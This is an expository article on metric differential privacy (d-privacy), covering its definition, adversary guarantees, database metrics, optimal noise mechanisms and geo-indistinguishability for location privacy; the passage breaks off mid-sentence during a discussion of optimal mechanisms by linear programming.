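# Metric differential privacy (d-privacy): the work of Catuscia Palamidessi, Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and colleagues

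## From differential privacy to distances between secrets

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published answer can reveal about any one person in a database. Organisations usually meet it by adding random noise to the statistics they release. d-privacy generalises this by making the limit depend on a distance between the possible true values. A noisy answer must hardly help anyone tell two close values apart, but it may help more with two distant ones. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues named d-privacy and developed its general theory in *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics* (2013).

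The four authors, Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis, Miguel Andrés, Nicolás Bordenabe and Catuscia Palamidessi, belonged to Comète, a research team that Palamidessi leads at the École Polytechnique near Paris and at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. They presented the paper in July 2013 at the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium in Bloomington, Indiana.

### The distance inside differential privacy

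A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a secret, the true value that needs protection, and gives out a noisy value. Write K for the mechanism, x for the secret, and K(x)(Z) for the probability that the output falls in a set Z when the secret is x. In the standard setting x is a whole database with one record per person, and two databases are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record. The mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours x and x' and every set Z,

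K(x)(Z) ≤ e^ε · K(x')(Z).

Reed and Pierce (2010), in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, imagine an adversary who knows the age of every patient in a hospital except John Doe. An exact answer to "how many patients are over 40?" would tell the adversary whether Doe is over 40. Adding noise obscures Doe's contribution while keeping the count useful. They also consider a patient who fears that a published statistic will lead an insurer to refuse cover. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so if the probability of refusal without the patient's record was 5%, including the record can raise it to at most about 5.5%.

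The definition mentions only neighbours, yet it fixes a bound for every pair of databases. Take two that differ in k records and change those records one at a time, which gives a chain x = x₀, x₁, …, xₖ = x'. Each step joins two neighbours, so the bound applies k times over:

K(x₀)(Z) ≤ e^ε · K(x₁)(Z) ≤ e^(2ε) · K(x₂)(Z) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · K(xₖ)(Z).

The number k is the Hamming distance between the databases, written d_h(x, x'). For any two databases at all, therefore,

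K(x)(Z) ≤ e^(ε × d_h(x, x')) · K(x')(Z).

With ε = 0.1 and ten differing records, the factor is e, or about 2.72. Setting the distance to 1 gives the original condition, so the two formulations are equivalent. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues start from the second formulation and call its exponent, ε × d_h(x, x'), the distinguishability level of the pair. The smaller this level is, the more alike the two output distributions have to be.

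### Why the Hamming distance is not always the right one

The Hamming distance counts how many records differ between two databases, but not by how much. Changing one person's salary from 20,000 to 20,001 produces a neighbouring database, and so does changing it from zero to a million. Differential privacy gives both pairs the same level of protection, ε. One might expect stronger protection for the first pair, since many queries, such as sums and averages, barely change when a salary changes by 1. Treating the pairs equally is most harmful when a query depends heavily on single records and forces the data holder to accept a large ε. Every value then gets weak protection, including close values that could have had strong protection.

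Researchers had already adapted differential privacy by redefining which datasets count as neighbours. When a family or other group has highly correlated values, two databases can be neighbours if they differ in any number of that group's records. For a social network, two friendship graphs can be neighbours if they differ in one link. This approach works as long as there is a natural smallest change to the data.

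A single person's location has no obvious neighbouring relation. If every two places on Earth are neighbours, the mechanism has to hide the continent as thoroughly as the street, and the output becomes nearly worthless for finding a restaurant. If only places within a hundred metres are neighbours, the definition already depends on distance. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of people in Paris, who may accept that a service learns they are in Paris and not in New York, but still not want it to learn that they are at the Moulin Rouge and not at their office in Place d'Italie. These people need a distinguishability level that grows with geographical distance.

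### The definition

Let d be a metric on the set of secrets, which may be databases, places, words or anything else. A mechanism K satisfies d-privacy if, for all secrets x and x' and every set Z of outputs,

K(x)(Z) ≤ e^(d(x, x')) · K(x')(Z).

Since x and x' can be swapped, the condition bounds the ratio of the two probabilities from both sides, so its logarithm lies between −d(x, x') and d(x, x'). A map is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and a d-private mechanism is such a map from secrets to probability distributions. This explains the later name "Lipschitz privacy". *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2013 to 2024, lists that name, "d_X-privacy" and "smooth differential privacy" as synonyms of "metric differential privacy".

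A metric obeys three rules. The distance from a secret to itself is zero, because nothing can distinguish a secret from itself. The distance is symmetric, because telling x from x' is the same task as telling x' from x. The third rule is the triangle inequality, d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(x₁, x₃) + d(x₃, x₂). If two secrets are both hard to tell from a third, they must be fairly hard to tell from each other. A function that broke this rule would be harmless but misleading. The bounds for the steps from x₁ to x₃ and from x₃ to x₂ multiply, as in the chain of databases above, so the mechanism would protect the pair x₁, x₂ better than d(x₁, x₂) suggested.

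An infinite distance between two secrets places no requirement on the mechanism for that pair, so a designer willing to reveal a user's country but not their town can set the distance between places in different countries to infinity. A distance of zero between different secrets forces the mechanism to treat them identically. A function with such zeros is a pseudometric rather than a metric. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues leave pseudometrics out of their theorems for simplicity, but Liu and Qiu (2026), in *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, include them in theirs.

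The definition contains no ε. In practice one takes a familiar distance and multiplies it by ε, which then has a unit, such as per year, per kilometre or per record, and is meaningless without it. An ε of 0.1 per metre gives a guarantee a thousand times weaker than an ε of 0.1 per kilometre. Distances between texts have no standard unit, which makes ε even harder to interpret. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026), a paper on protecting the graphs of facts from which language models retrieve information, therefore requires authors to specify the metric and its scale together with ε.

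Standard differential privacy is the special case d = ε × d_h. Local differential privacy is the special case where d(x, x') = ε whenever x and x' differ, so one bound ε covers every pair of possible values. Each person randomises their own value before sending it, and even the collector sees only the randomised value. An old survey technique works this way. The respondent tosses a coin, answers honestly on heads, and on tails lets a second toss decide between yes and no. People whose true answer is yes then say yes with probability 3/4, and the others say yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

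As an invented example, suppose the secret is a person's age and d is 0.1 times the difference in years. For ages 40 and 41, the probabilities of any output may differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.105. For ages 40 and 60, the factor is e^2, about 7.39. If the mechanism outputs a number between 35 and 45 half the time when the true age is 40, it must do so at least 45% of the time when the true age is 41, and at least about 7% of the time when it is 60. An observer who sees "38" therefore learns something about the person's generation but very little about their exact age.

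Chatzikokolakis and colleagues mention an approximate version that allows a small additive error δ on top of the factor, but leave it for future work. Others have since used it, including *FedXDS* (2026), a method for training a model across several data holders without pooling their data. FedXDS needs the δ because it adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

### Later processing and repeated releases

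Two properties make differential privacy practical, and both survive the change of metric.

Applying a function f to the output cannot weaken the guarantee, provided f has no other access to the secret. The result lands in a set W exactly when the original output lands in the set of values that f sends to W, and the d-privacy bound already covers that set. If f makes random choices, the bound holds for each outcome of those choices and hence for their average. *DP-MIND* (2026), a framework for putting questions about a private text to an outside language model, invokes the rule in this form. The rule matters most when the recipient is hostile. Liu and Qiu assume a server that knows the mechanism, may hold good prior information about the user, and computes whatever it likes from the report, but none of that computation changes the factor that the mechanism guarantees.

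When the same secret is used in successive releases, the distances in their privacy guarantees add up. Let K₁ satisfy d₁-privacy and K₂, with fresh randomness, satisfy d₂-privacy. The probability of seeing z₁ and then z₂ is the product K₁(x)(z₁) · K₂(x)(z₂). Replacing x by x' multiplies the first factor by at most e^(d₁(x, x')) and the second by at most e^(d₂(x, x')), so it multiplies the product by at most e^(d₁(x, x') + d₂(x, x')). The argument still works if the second mechanism is chosen based on the first output.

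Privacy losses add up, which limits how often the same data can be reported. Ten independent reports of the same age, each at 0.1 per year, amount to 1 per year, and the factor between 40 and 41 rises from 1.105 to 2.72. Reed and Pierce explain that anyone allowed to repeat a query on an ordinary database indefinitely will eventually learn the true answer despite the noise, so the data holder has to fix a total privacy budget in advance and stop answering once analysts have used it up.

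### Comparing two metrics

A smaller metric gives a stronger privacy requirement. If d(x, x') ≤ d'(x, x') for every pair of secrets, then d-privacy implies d'-privacy, because a factor of at most e^d is also at most e^(d').

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues use this to resolve a minor inconsistency in the literature. Some papers call two databases neighbours when replacing a record in one produces the other, and others when removing a record does. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the removal distance is at least the replacement distance and at most twice it. A guarantee of ε under replacement therefore gives the same ε under removal. A guarantee of ε under removal gives at worst 2ε under replacement, so the two conventions are interchangeable for most purposes.

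Often neither metric is smaller for every pair of secrets, and then neither guarantee implies the other. For example, the age mechanism above, at 0.1 per year, is far stricter than local differential privacy at ε = 2 for ages one year apart, allowing a factor of 1.105 rather than 7.39. The two agree at twenty years. At forty years d-privacy allows a factor of about 55, while the local guarantee still allows only 7.39. One can always convert d-privacy to local differential privacy by taking the worst case, but the resulting guarantee is weak. Over ages from 0 to 100, the d-private mechanism satisfies local differential privacy only with ε = 10, a factor of roughly 22,000.

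Supporters of d-privacy often claim that it gives better accuracy than local differential privacy. Xie and colleagues list this among its advantages, especially for data with many dimensions such as images and text. The gain is real, but one tradeoff is weaker protection for distant pairs. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether those are the pairs people care about. For example, the age mechanism does little for a person of 60 who wants to pass for 40.

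### Precursors

Reed and Pierce had already written down the inequality in 2010, in almost the same notation, and remarked that generalising differential privacy to other types of data is "straightforward". They wanted to check programs automatically, so they designed a programming language in which every type of data has a metric and the type of a function records how much it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the distance between random outputs is the logarithm of the probability ratio, differential privacy is a case of a function not magnifying distances. A program that passes the language's type check is then private without a separate proof. After stating the general inequality, Reed and Pierce return to databases.

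In *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy*, Barthe, Köpf and colleagues (2012) also wanted to verify programs, including ones that such type systems cannot handle. They built CertiPriv on top of Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer, and produced the first machine-checked proofs for several standard mechanisms. Their definition bounds the output probabilities for any two initial memory states that satisfy a chosen relation, such as being at distance at most 1. They note that one can read this as a continuity property of a map between metric spaces.

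The third precursor comes from outside privacy research. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011, presented at a conference in 2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues ask when a classifier treats people fairly, for instance when an advertising network decides which credit card offers to show a visitor. They propose that similar people should face similar probabilities of each outcome. A metric defines how far apart two people are for the task at hand, and the distance between their outcome distributions must not exceed the distance between the two people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues consider two distances between distributions, and with the logarithmic one this condition is exactly the d-privacy inequality. They also note that differential privacy follows when databases replace people. They acknowledge that justifying the metric is among the hardest parts of the scheme, and suggest that a regulator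 or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues credit all three papers. They regard fairness as one of many notions that a metric can express. The difference, they say, is that Dwork and colleagues measure distances between individuals, while their own metrics depend on the individuals' values. They claim to do something new by studying the choice of metric independently of any one application. They examine what a given metric guarantees against an adversary with prior knowledge, and for which queries it admits a mechanism that is optimal for every user.

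## What the guarantee means and how accurately queries can be answered

### What an adversary can learn

The d-privacy inequality constrains the mechanism, but it does not mention what anyone concludes from the output. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues supply this with two theorems. Both concern an adversary who starts with a prior π over the secrets, sees that the output lies in a set Z, and updates by Bayes' rule to a posterior σ:

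σ(x) = π(x) · K(x)(Z) / Σ π(x') · K(x')(Z),

where the sum runs over all secrets x'. Both theorems hold for every prior, so the designer does not have to guess what the adversary already knows.

The replacement theorem compares two situations. In one, the mechanism receives the true secret x, and the adversary reaches the posterior σ₁. In the other, someone first replaces x by another secret φ(x), and the adversary, who knows the rule φ, reaches σ₂. Let d(φ) be the largest distance by which φ moves any secret. If the mechanism is d-private, then for every secret x

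e^(−2·d(φ)) · σ₂(x) ≤ σ₁(x) ≤ e^(2·d(φ)) · σ₂(x).

The 2 comes from Bayes' rule, since the replacement changes both the numerator and the denominator by a factor of at most e^(d(φ)). For the age mechanism with a level of 0.1 per year, φ could round ages to the nearest ten. Rounding changes each age by at most five years, so d(φ) is 0.5, and the two posteriors differ by a factor of at most e, about 2.72.

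The neighbourhood theorem compares the posterior with the prior. Suppose the adversary already knows that the secret lies in a set N, and let d(N) be the diameter of N, the largest distance between two of its members. Write π|N and σ|N for the prior and posterior restricted to N. Then for every x in N

e^(−d(N)) · π|N(x) ≤ σ|N(x) ≤ e^(d(N)) · π|N(x).

An adversary who knows that a person is 40 or 41, and thinks both equally likely, can become at most 52.5% sure of either age. If the two possible ages are 40 and 60, the limit is 88%.

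Each theorem has a converse, which holds under two conditions. First, any two secrets must be connected by a chain whose steps add up exactly to their distance. Second, for the replacement theorem, each step must have a permitted φ that swaps its two ends and moves no secret further than the length of that step. For the neighbourhood theorem, each step must instead have a permitted N that contains both ends and whose diameter is the step's length. The collection of all pairs of secrets always meets these conditions, so d-privacy is equivalent to the neighbourhood bound for all pairs. The usual neighbourhoods in standard differential privacy, which are sets of databases that agree on every record but one, meet them too. The usual replacement overwrites one person's record with a fixed value, so it cannot swap two databases, and only the forward direction of the theorem holds.

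Neither theorem guarantees that the adversary learns nothing. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues recall an example from Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy. An adversary knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing that average, even with noise, gives away her height. This is consistent with the replacement theorem because the adversary learns just as much if someone overwrites her record. It is also consistent with the neighbourhood theorem, which covers an adversary who already knows every other record. That adversary could work out the average almost exactly before it was published, while someone with less knowledge can learn far more from it.

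### Adding noise to an answer

Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, is the most common way to achieve differential privacy, and the construction carries over to other metrics. For a true value y, the mechanism draws an output z with density

D(y)(z) = λ(z) · e^(−d(y, z)),

where λ must make the total probability 1 for every y. The triangle inequality gives d(y', z) ≤ d(y', y) + d(y, z), so e^(−d(y, z)) is at most e^(d(y, y')) · e^(−d(y', z)). The factor λ(z) is the same for y and y', and d-privacy follows. On the real line with distance ε·|y − z|, λ is the constant ε/2 and the average error is 1/ε. On a bounded, evenly spaced grid, the same recipe gives the truncated geometric mechanism. Its probabilities shrink by a constant factor with each step away from the truth, and the two end points absorb whatever would have fallen outside the grid.

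For some spaces, no suitable λ exists. The designer then has to normalise separately for each y, which can introduce another factor of e^(d(y, y')), and must halve the exponent to compensate.

In a database, the secret is the whole set of records, but the data holder adds noise to the answer to a query f. The query's sensitivity Δ is the most its answer can change per unit of distance between databases. A mechanism that is d-private on answers is then Δ·d-private on databases. To guarantee ε per unit of database distance, the data holder adds Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε, so the metric on databases affects accuracy only through Δ.

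### Metrics for databases

The Manhattan distance between two databases is the sum of the differences between corresponding values. Dividing it by the width of the permitted range gives the normalised Manhattan distance, under which databases that differ in one record are at most 1 apart. This distance never exceeds the Hamming distance, so an ε guarantee under it implies standard ε-differential privacy and protects close values better. For example, suppose salaries range from zero to a million, and an adversary knows every record except one salary, which they know is between 20,000 and 30,000. The reported answer can change their beliefs about where the salary lies within that band by a factor of at most e^(0.01·ε).

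The stronger guarantee needs no extra noise for sums, averages and percentiles (which include the minimum, median and maximum). These queries change most when a record jumps from one end of the range to the other, and for such a jump both distances equal 1. The sensitivity is therefore the width of the range in both cases, so anyone who adds Laplace noise to these queries for standard differential privacy already provides the extra protection. For averages this figure is pessimistic, because Chatzikokolakis and colleagues allow for databases in which all but one person is absent. Other queries do need more noise. For example, the number of people over 40 changes by 1 when someone's age goes from 40 to 41. If ages range from 0 to 100, that one-year change is only a hundredth of the range, so the sensitivity rises from 1 to 100.

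Plain Manhattan distance, without the division, protects the exact value but reveals roughly what it is. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a social network that stores registration dates as days since 1 January 2000, with values up to about 5,000, and publishes the earliest date among some group of members. The date is not sensitive, but an exact one could identify a person. Changing one record can shift the minimum by 5,000 days, so the sensitivity is 5,000 under Hamming distance, compared with 1 under Manhattan distance. They compare standard differential privacy at ε with a Manhattan guarantee of ε/5 per day, which gives the same protection to dates five days apart. The figures below are for ε = 0.1.

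| | Standard differential privacy | Manhattan distance, ε/5 per day |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace scale | 50,000 days | 50 days |
| Chance of an error under 100 days | 0.2% | 86% |
| Level if one date moves by 5 days | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Level if one date moves by a year | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Level if one date moves by 5,000 days | 0.1 | 100 |

Noise with a scale of 137 years makes the standard answer useless. The Manhattan answer is usable, but a level of 7.3 lets the probability of an answer change by a factor of nearly 1,500, so the guarantee does little to hide the year in which someone joined. It hides a person's presence in the group no better, because Chatzikokolakis and colleagues place an absent record at the maximum distance from every value, which gives a level of 100. They argue that making dates within five days of each other hard to tell apart can be enough to prevent identification, but whether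 it is enough depends on how many people registered in those five days.

Smart electricity meters need a third metric. Some send a reading every two seconds, and researchers have identified appliances, television channels and even films from such traces. The electricity company already knows roughly what every reading is, so all of them need protection at once. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues use the maximum metric, under which the distance between two traces is the largest difference between corresponding readings. They add Laplace noise to the trace of five minutes of a *Star Trek* film, sampled every ten seconds, and judge from a graph of the result that the film is no longer recognisable, but they do not test this with an identification attack. Adding independent noise at ε to each reading also gives a weaker guarantee for longer traces, because the privacy parameters add up, reaching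 30ε for 30 readings under the maximum metric.

### When one mechanism suits every user

Laplace noise is one way to meet a privacy guarantee, but another mechanism with the same guarantee might serve a particular user better. *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms* (Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2008) describes a user by a prior over the true answer and a loss function that never falls as the error grows. One user may care about the average error, another only about whether the answer is exactly right. Users may also reinterpret the output. For example, someone who knows the count cannot be 0 can read a reported 0 as 1. A mechanism is universally optimal if every such user does at least as well with it as with any other mechanism that offers the same privacy. The paper proves that the geometric mechanism is universally optimal for a counting query, such as the number of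 patients over 40. *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (Gupte and Sundararajan, 2010) proves the same for risk-averse users, who minimise their worst expected loss over a set of answers they consider possible.

Counting is almost the only query with a universally optimal mechanism. Brenner and Nissim (2010), in *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms*, draw a graph with a point for each possible answer and a link between two answers whenever neighbouring databases can produce them. For a count, this graph is a path, because one record changes the count by at most 1. No mechanism is universally optimal if the graph contains a cycle, or if it branches and ε is small enough. This rules out universally optimal mechanisms for sums of values with more than two levels, histograms with three or more categories, and bundles of two or more counts.

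The smallest example is a database with a single record, whose value is 0, 1 or 2. Let ε be ln 2, so that probabilities may differ by at most a factor of 2. If a user considers the three values equally likely, only one mechanism is best for guessing correctly. It reports the truth with probability 1/2 and each other value with probability 1/4. A second user, who knows that the value is 0 or 1, would like a mechanism that picks the right one with probability 2/3. Brenner and Nissim show that no mechanism can satisfy both users. Under the first user's mechanism, an output of 2 is equally likely whether the value is 0 or 1, so it doesn't help the second user, who guesses correctly with probability 5/8, slightly less than 2/3.

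Chatzikokolakis and colleagues avoid the obstacle by changing the metric. Under Hamming distance, a change from 0 to 2 counts the same as a change from 0 to 1, so the three answers form a triangle. Under Manhattan distance, the change from 0 to 2 counts twice as much, so the answers lie on a line, as they do for a counting query. The general condition is uniform sensitivity. It requires a chain of intermediate answers between any two answers, with steps that add up exactly to the distance between them. For each step, some pair of databases must also change the answer by the full amount the sensitivity Δ allows. Ordinary sensitivity ensures that a mechanism that is private on answers protects the databases, and uniform sensitivity ensures that only such mechanisms do. The permitted mechanisms are then exactly those for a counting query on the same grid, up to a rescaling of ε, so the theorem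 of Ghosh and colleagues applies.

This approach proves that the truncated geometric mechanism is universally optimal for sums, averages and percentiles under both Manhattan metrics, and for averages and percentiles under the maximum metric. The proofs assume bounded values on an evenly spaced grid, noise that depends on the database only through the true answer, and Bayesian users whose loss never falls as the numerical error grows. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues say the results also extend to risk-averse users. The noise assumption is essential because Ghosh and colleagues showed that without it even counting queries have no universally optimal mechanism.

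These theorems are compatible with the impossibility result because they compare the geometric mechanism with a different set of mechanisms. In the one-record example, the normalised Manhattan distance between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so at ε = ln 2 the probabilities can differ by at most a factor of √2. A user who knows that the value is 0 or 1 then guesses correctly with probability at most 0.59, compared with 0.67 under standard differential privacy. A data holder who would have added geometric noise anyway gets the extra protection without losing accuracy, but a user who could otherwise have had a tailor-made mechanism does lose accuracy.

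*Universal Optimality and Robust Utility Bounds for Metric Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, McIver and colleagues, including Palamidessi, 2022) extended the question to any metric on a finite set of secrets and to any loss function, including ones that do not grow with the error. With two secrets, randomised response (the coin-tossing survey technique) is best for all users, whatever their prior and loss function. With three or more, no mechanism is best for all users under any metric. However, every metric has a mechanism that is optimal for some non-trivial loss function whatever the prior. Local differential privacy, where all pairs of secrets have the same level, does worst. With three or more secrets, it has no such mechanism for any loss that strictly increases with distance, or for users who only want to guess correctly. Brenner and Nissim had proved the latter only beyond a threshold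 for ε, which Fernandes and colleagues removed. They explain that a mechanism can separate one chosen pair of secrets as sharply as d-privacy allows, but cannot do so for every pair at once.

Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015), in *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, proved that under d-privacy on the real line, Laplace noise has the smallest mean squared error of any noise that does not depend on the secret. The staircase mechanism, whose density falls in steps, does better under standard differential privacy. *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* (2015) explains that it violates d-privacy because, at the edge of a step, two arbitrarily close secrets produce the same output with clearly different probabilities. Fernandes, McIver and Morgan (2021), in *The Laplace Mechanism has optimal utility for differential privacy over continuous queries*,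 established that the Laplace mechanism is also optimal for Bayesian users in the continuous setting.

### Choosing the metric and interpreting ε

A badly chosen metric can leave sensitive information unprotected. In an example from *Not All Attributes are Created Equal* (Kamalaruban, Perrier and colleagues, 2018), a database records each person's gender, age group and whether they are native to the country, and only being native is sensitive. The data holder adds noise to any query that involves natives and answers all others exactly. An analyst can then ask for the number of non-natives and subtract it from the publicly known total to get the exact number of natives. The scheme's privacy budgets violate the symmetry that a metric requires. Kamalaruban and colleagues repair it with a proper metric that takes the smaller of the two values' budgets for each attribute on which two people differ,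 then adds these budgets up.

The rules for a metric exclude that mistake, but they allow a metric that is consistent but too lenient. The registration-date guarantee is valid, yet it fails a member who wants to hide the year. A defender of d-privacy can reply that standard differential privacy also depends on a choice of metric, the Hamming distance, and that d-privacy at least makes that choice explicit, so the neighbourhood theorem can translate it into what an adversary can learn. This is a good answer to the charge that d-privacy is uniquely arbitrary, but it gives little help to someone who has to pick a metric. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, find that most work adopts a standard distance without a principled way to select it or adapt it to the data.

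Once the metric is fixed, ε still describes only the worst case. In *Beyond Epsilon*, Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) analyse local differential privacy using quantitative information flow, a theory that measures how much a mechanism improves an adversary's prospects. They show that e^ε is the largest factor by which any output can improve any adversary's prospects. The largest factor for the average over outputs is the sum, over all outputs, of each output's highest probability under any secret. In the coin-tossing survey, e^ε is 3, and an adversary who thought a "yes" 1% likely can move to almost 3%. The average-case maximum is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, which matches an adversary whose chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Two mechanisms with the same ε can have different average-case maximums. Gonze and colleagues found that some data-collection protocols reputed to be optimal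 leak strictly more than a rival at the same ε, or cannot be ranked against it.

The average-case number can also be used to compare metrics. Fernandes and colleagues derived its maximum over all mechanisms that satisfy d-privacy for a given metric. With 100 equally likely secrets and a level of ln 2 between every pair, as in local differential privacy, an adversary's chance of guessing the secret rises from 1% to at most about 2%. If the secrets are instead arranged in a row, with a level of ln 2 between neighbours, the chance can rise to 34%. These figures also measure accuracy, because a legitimate user who needs the exact value has the same chance of guessing it as the adversary.

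## Hiding a location: geo-indistinguishability

The four researchers who named d-privacy also developed its most studied application, hiding a location. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) uses ε times the straight-line distance between two places as the metric and shows how a phone can produce suitable noise. The paper was presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in Berlin in November 2013 and received a test-of-time award from the conference in 2023.

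Their example is a user in Les Deux Magots, a Paris café, who wants a list of nearby restaurants from a search service they do not trust. The phone sends a noisy location z instead of the true location x. Older methods sent the true location along with several decoys, or reported a zone that contained several places. The decoy method fails if an adversary can rule out some of the decoys as implausible.

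### Choosing a radius and a level

The user picks a radius r that matters to them and a distinguishability level l for places that far apart, and sets ε = l/r. In the running example, l is ln 4 and r is 200 metres, so ε is about 6.93 per kilometre. Two places 200 metres apart then produce any given report with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most 4. At 100 metres the maximum factor is 2, and at one kilometre it is 4⁵, or 1,024.

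As with Terry Gross's height, background knowledge can make an imprecise answer revealing. If an adversary already knows that the user is at an airport, any reported location accurate enough for finding a nearby restaurant will reveal which airport.

### Drawing the noise

On an unbounded plane, the planar Laplace mechanism reports z with density

D(x)(z) = (ε²/2π) · e^(−ε·d(x, z)).

The factor ε²/2π is the same for every x, so the exponent does not need halving. The density depends only on the distance from x, so the phone can draw a direction and a distance separately. It draws the direction uniformly. The distance r has density ε²·r·e^(−εr), where the factor r appears because larger rings around x have more area. The most likely distance is therefore 1/ε, or 144 metres in the running example, even though the density over locations is highest at x itself. The average distance is 2/ε, or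 289 metres.

The probability that the noise moves the point by at most r is

C(r) = 1 − (1 + εr) · e^(−εr).

To draw a distance, the phone picks a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 and solves C(r) = p. Writing w for −(1 + εr) turns this equation into w·e^w = (p − 1)/e, where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. The Lambert W function, which many numerical libraries include, solves equations of this form. Its branch −1 gives

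r = −(1/ε) · (W₋₁((p − 1)/e) + 1).

Adding separate Laplace noise to the two coordinates is simpler but gives a weaker guarantee along diagonals. For two places 200 metres apart on a diagonal, the coordinate differences add up to 283 metres, so the factor rises from 4 to about 7.1.

A real phone also has to round z to a grid. With exact arithmetic, rounding would not weaken the privacy guarantee, because no processing of the output does. But a computer stores angles with limited precision, so the points it can generate spread out with distance from x, until they are further apart than the grid points. Some grid points are then possible outputs for one true location but not for another, which makes the ratio of their probabilities infinite. Andrés and colleagues fix this by limiting the range and drawing the noise with a slightly smaller ε. At ordinary double precision and a range of 100 kilometres,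 the adjustment is negligible.

Finally, the phone moves any point outside a fixed region, such as a city, to the nearest grid point inside it. The region must not depend on where the user is. Limiting the noise to, say, one kilometre from the user would break the guarantee, because some reports would then be possible from one location but impossible from a nearby one.

### Searching for restaurants

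A noisy location is accurate enough for a weather forecast, but a restaurant search centred on it can miss places near the user. Andrés and colleagues therefore have the phone request results for a larger circle around z and discard those too far from x. In the running example, the user wants restaurants within 300 metres. The noise stays under 690 metres with probability 0.95, so a search radius of 990 metres covers the whole area of interest at least 95% of the time. The app has to fix this radius in advance, because a radius adjusted to the noise it had just drawn would reveal how far z was from the user.

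Hiding the location requires downloading extra data. Using Google's Places service, Andrés and colleagues counted 137 restaurants per square kilometre in Paris, each with 0.84 KB of information. The larger circle has nearly eleven times the area of the smaller one, which adds about 318 KB per search. In Buenos Aires, with 22 restaurants per square kilometre, it adds 51 KB. The strictest setting they tried, with a level of ln 2 at 200 metres and 99% coverage, adds 1.7 MB in Paris, which they compare to 35 seconds of YouTube at the time.

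The service does not have to cooperate, so the noise can come from software on the user's own device. Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014), in *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy*, point to the use of Location Guard, a browser extension with public source code, as evidence that people care about location privacy. By 2017 developers had put planar Laplace noise into plug-ins for browsers and for mobile apps, according to Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*

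### Repeated reports

If a phone sends n reports with independent noise, the guarantee weakens from ε to nε. In the running example, two reports from the same café allow a factor of 16 at 200 metres, and five allow 1,024. An adversary can exploit this by averaging the reports. A single report is off by 289 metres on average, but the mean of 100 reports from the same home is off by only about 31 metres.

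One remedy is to add fresh noise less often. Xie and colleagues describe a predictive mechanism from 2014 that uses the correlation between successive points of a journey. A prediction based on reports the phone has already sent reveals nothing new, so only the check that it is accurate uses privacy budget. This helps when people are moving, but not when they send reports from the same home or office for years.

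*Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati, 2015) proposes putting a fence around those places. The distance between any two points inside the fence is set to zero, so the phone reports a random point in the fenced area and the guarantee inside it never weakens. The distance between a point inside and a point outside is infinite, so the adversary always knows whether the user is inside the fence, but the reports don't reveal where in the fenced area the user is.

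### Adapting the noise to the map

The same paper addresses the problem that a given distance hides people better in some places than in others. A circle with a radius of 300 metres contains many shops and homes in central Paris, but it may contain little besides fields in the countryside, or only a hospital in a city. Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati divide the map into cells of 100 by 100 metres and score how well each cell hides a person, based partly on its area and partly on the buildings, shops and restaurants listed in OpenStreetMap, a public map database. An average city circle with a radius of 300 metres scores 1, as does an empty circle with a radius of three kilometres. An algorithm then links cells to their neighbours until every cell has a total score of at least 1 within a distance of ln 2 in the new metric, at least 4 within twice that distance, and so on. The resulting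 "elastic" metric requires more noise where the map is empty.

The algorithm handled 562,500 cells around Paris in less than a day on a small rented server. The authors tuned planar Laplace noise to match elastic noise's average accuracy in central Paris, then tested both mechanisms on check-ins from two social networks, Gowalla and Brightkite. In the suburb of Nanterre, an adversary trying to identify the user's exact place from planar Laplace reports failed as little as 62% of the time, and elastic noise made failure more likely. In the centre, elastic noise gave slightly less protection against an adversary who only wanted to get close to the true location. On the Gowalla data, this adversary's median error was 1,056 metres with elastic noise and 1,180 metres with planar Laplace noise.

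The noise also moves some points to places where hardly anyone goes, such as a river. Remapping, a technique from 2017, moves each noisy point to the position with the smallest expected error, given data on where people usually are. It processes only the output, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. Oya and colleagues measured the gain on Gowalla check-ins. At ε = 6.67 per kilometre, close to the running example, remapping cut the average error from 300 to 159 metres. Large errors shrank less, with the 95th-percentile error falling by about a fifth, to 565 metres.

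### Optimal mechanisms by linear programming

Remapping improves an existing mechanism, but one can also search directly for the most accurate mechanism that satisfies the guarantee. Andrés and colleagues tested planar Laplace noise on a nine-by-nine grid of 100-metre squares. At equal accuracy, it protected users better than reporting only which 300-metre block they were in, but a mechanism tailored to the user's likely locations could protect them even better.

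Bordenabe and colleagues showed how to tailor a mechanism without giving up geo-indistinguishability. Let k(x, z) be the probability of reporting z from x, and π(x) the share of time the user spends at x. They minimise the average error

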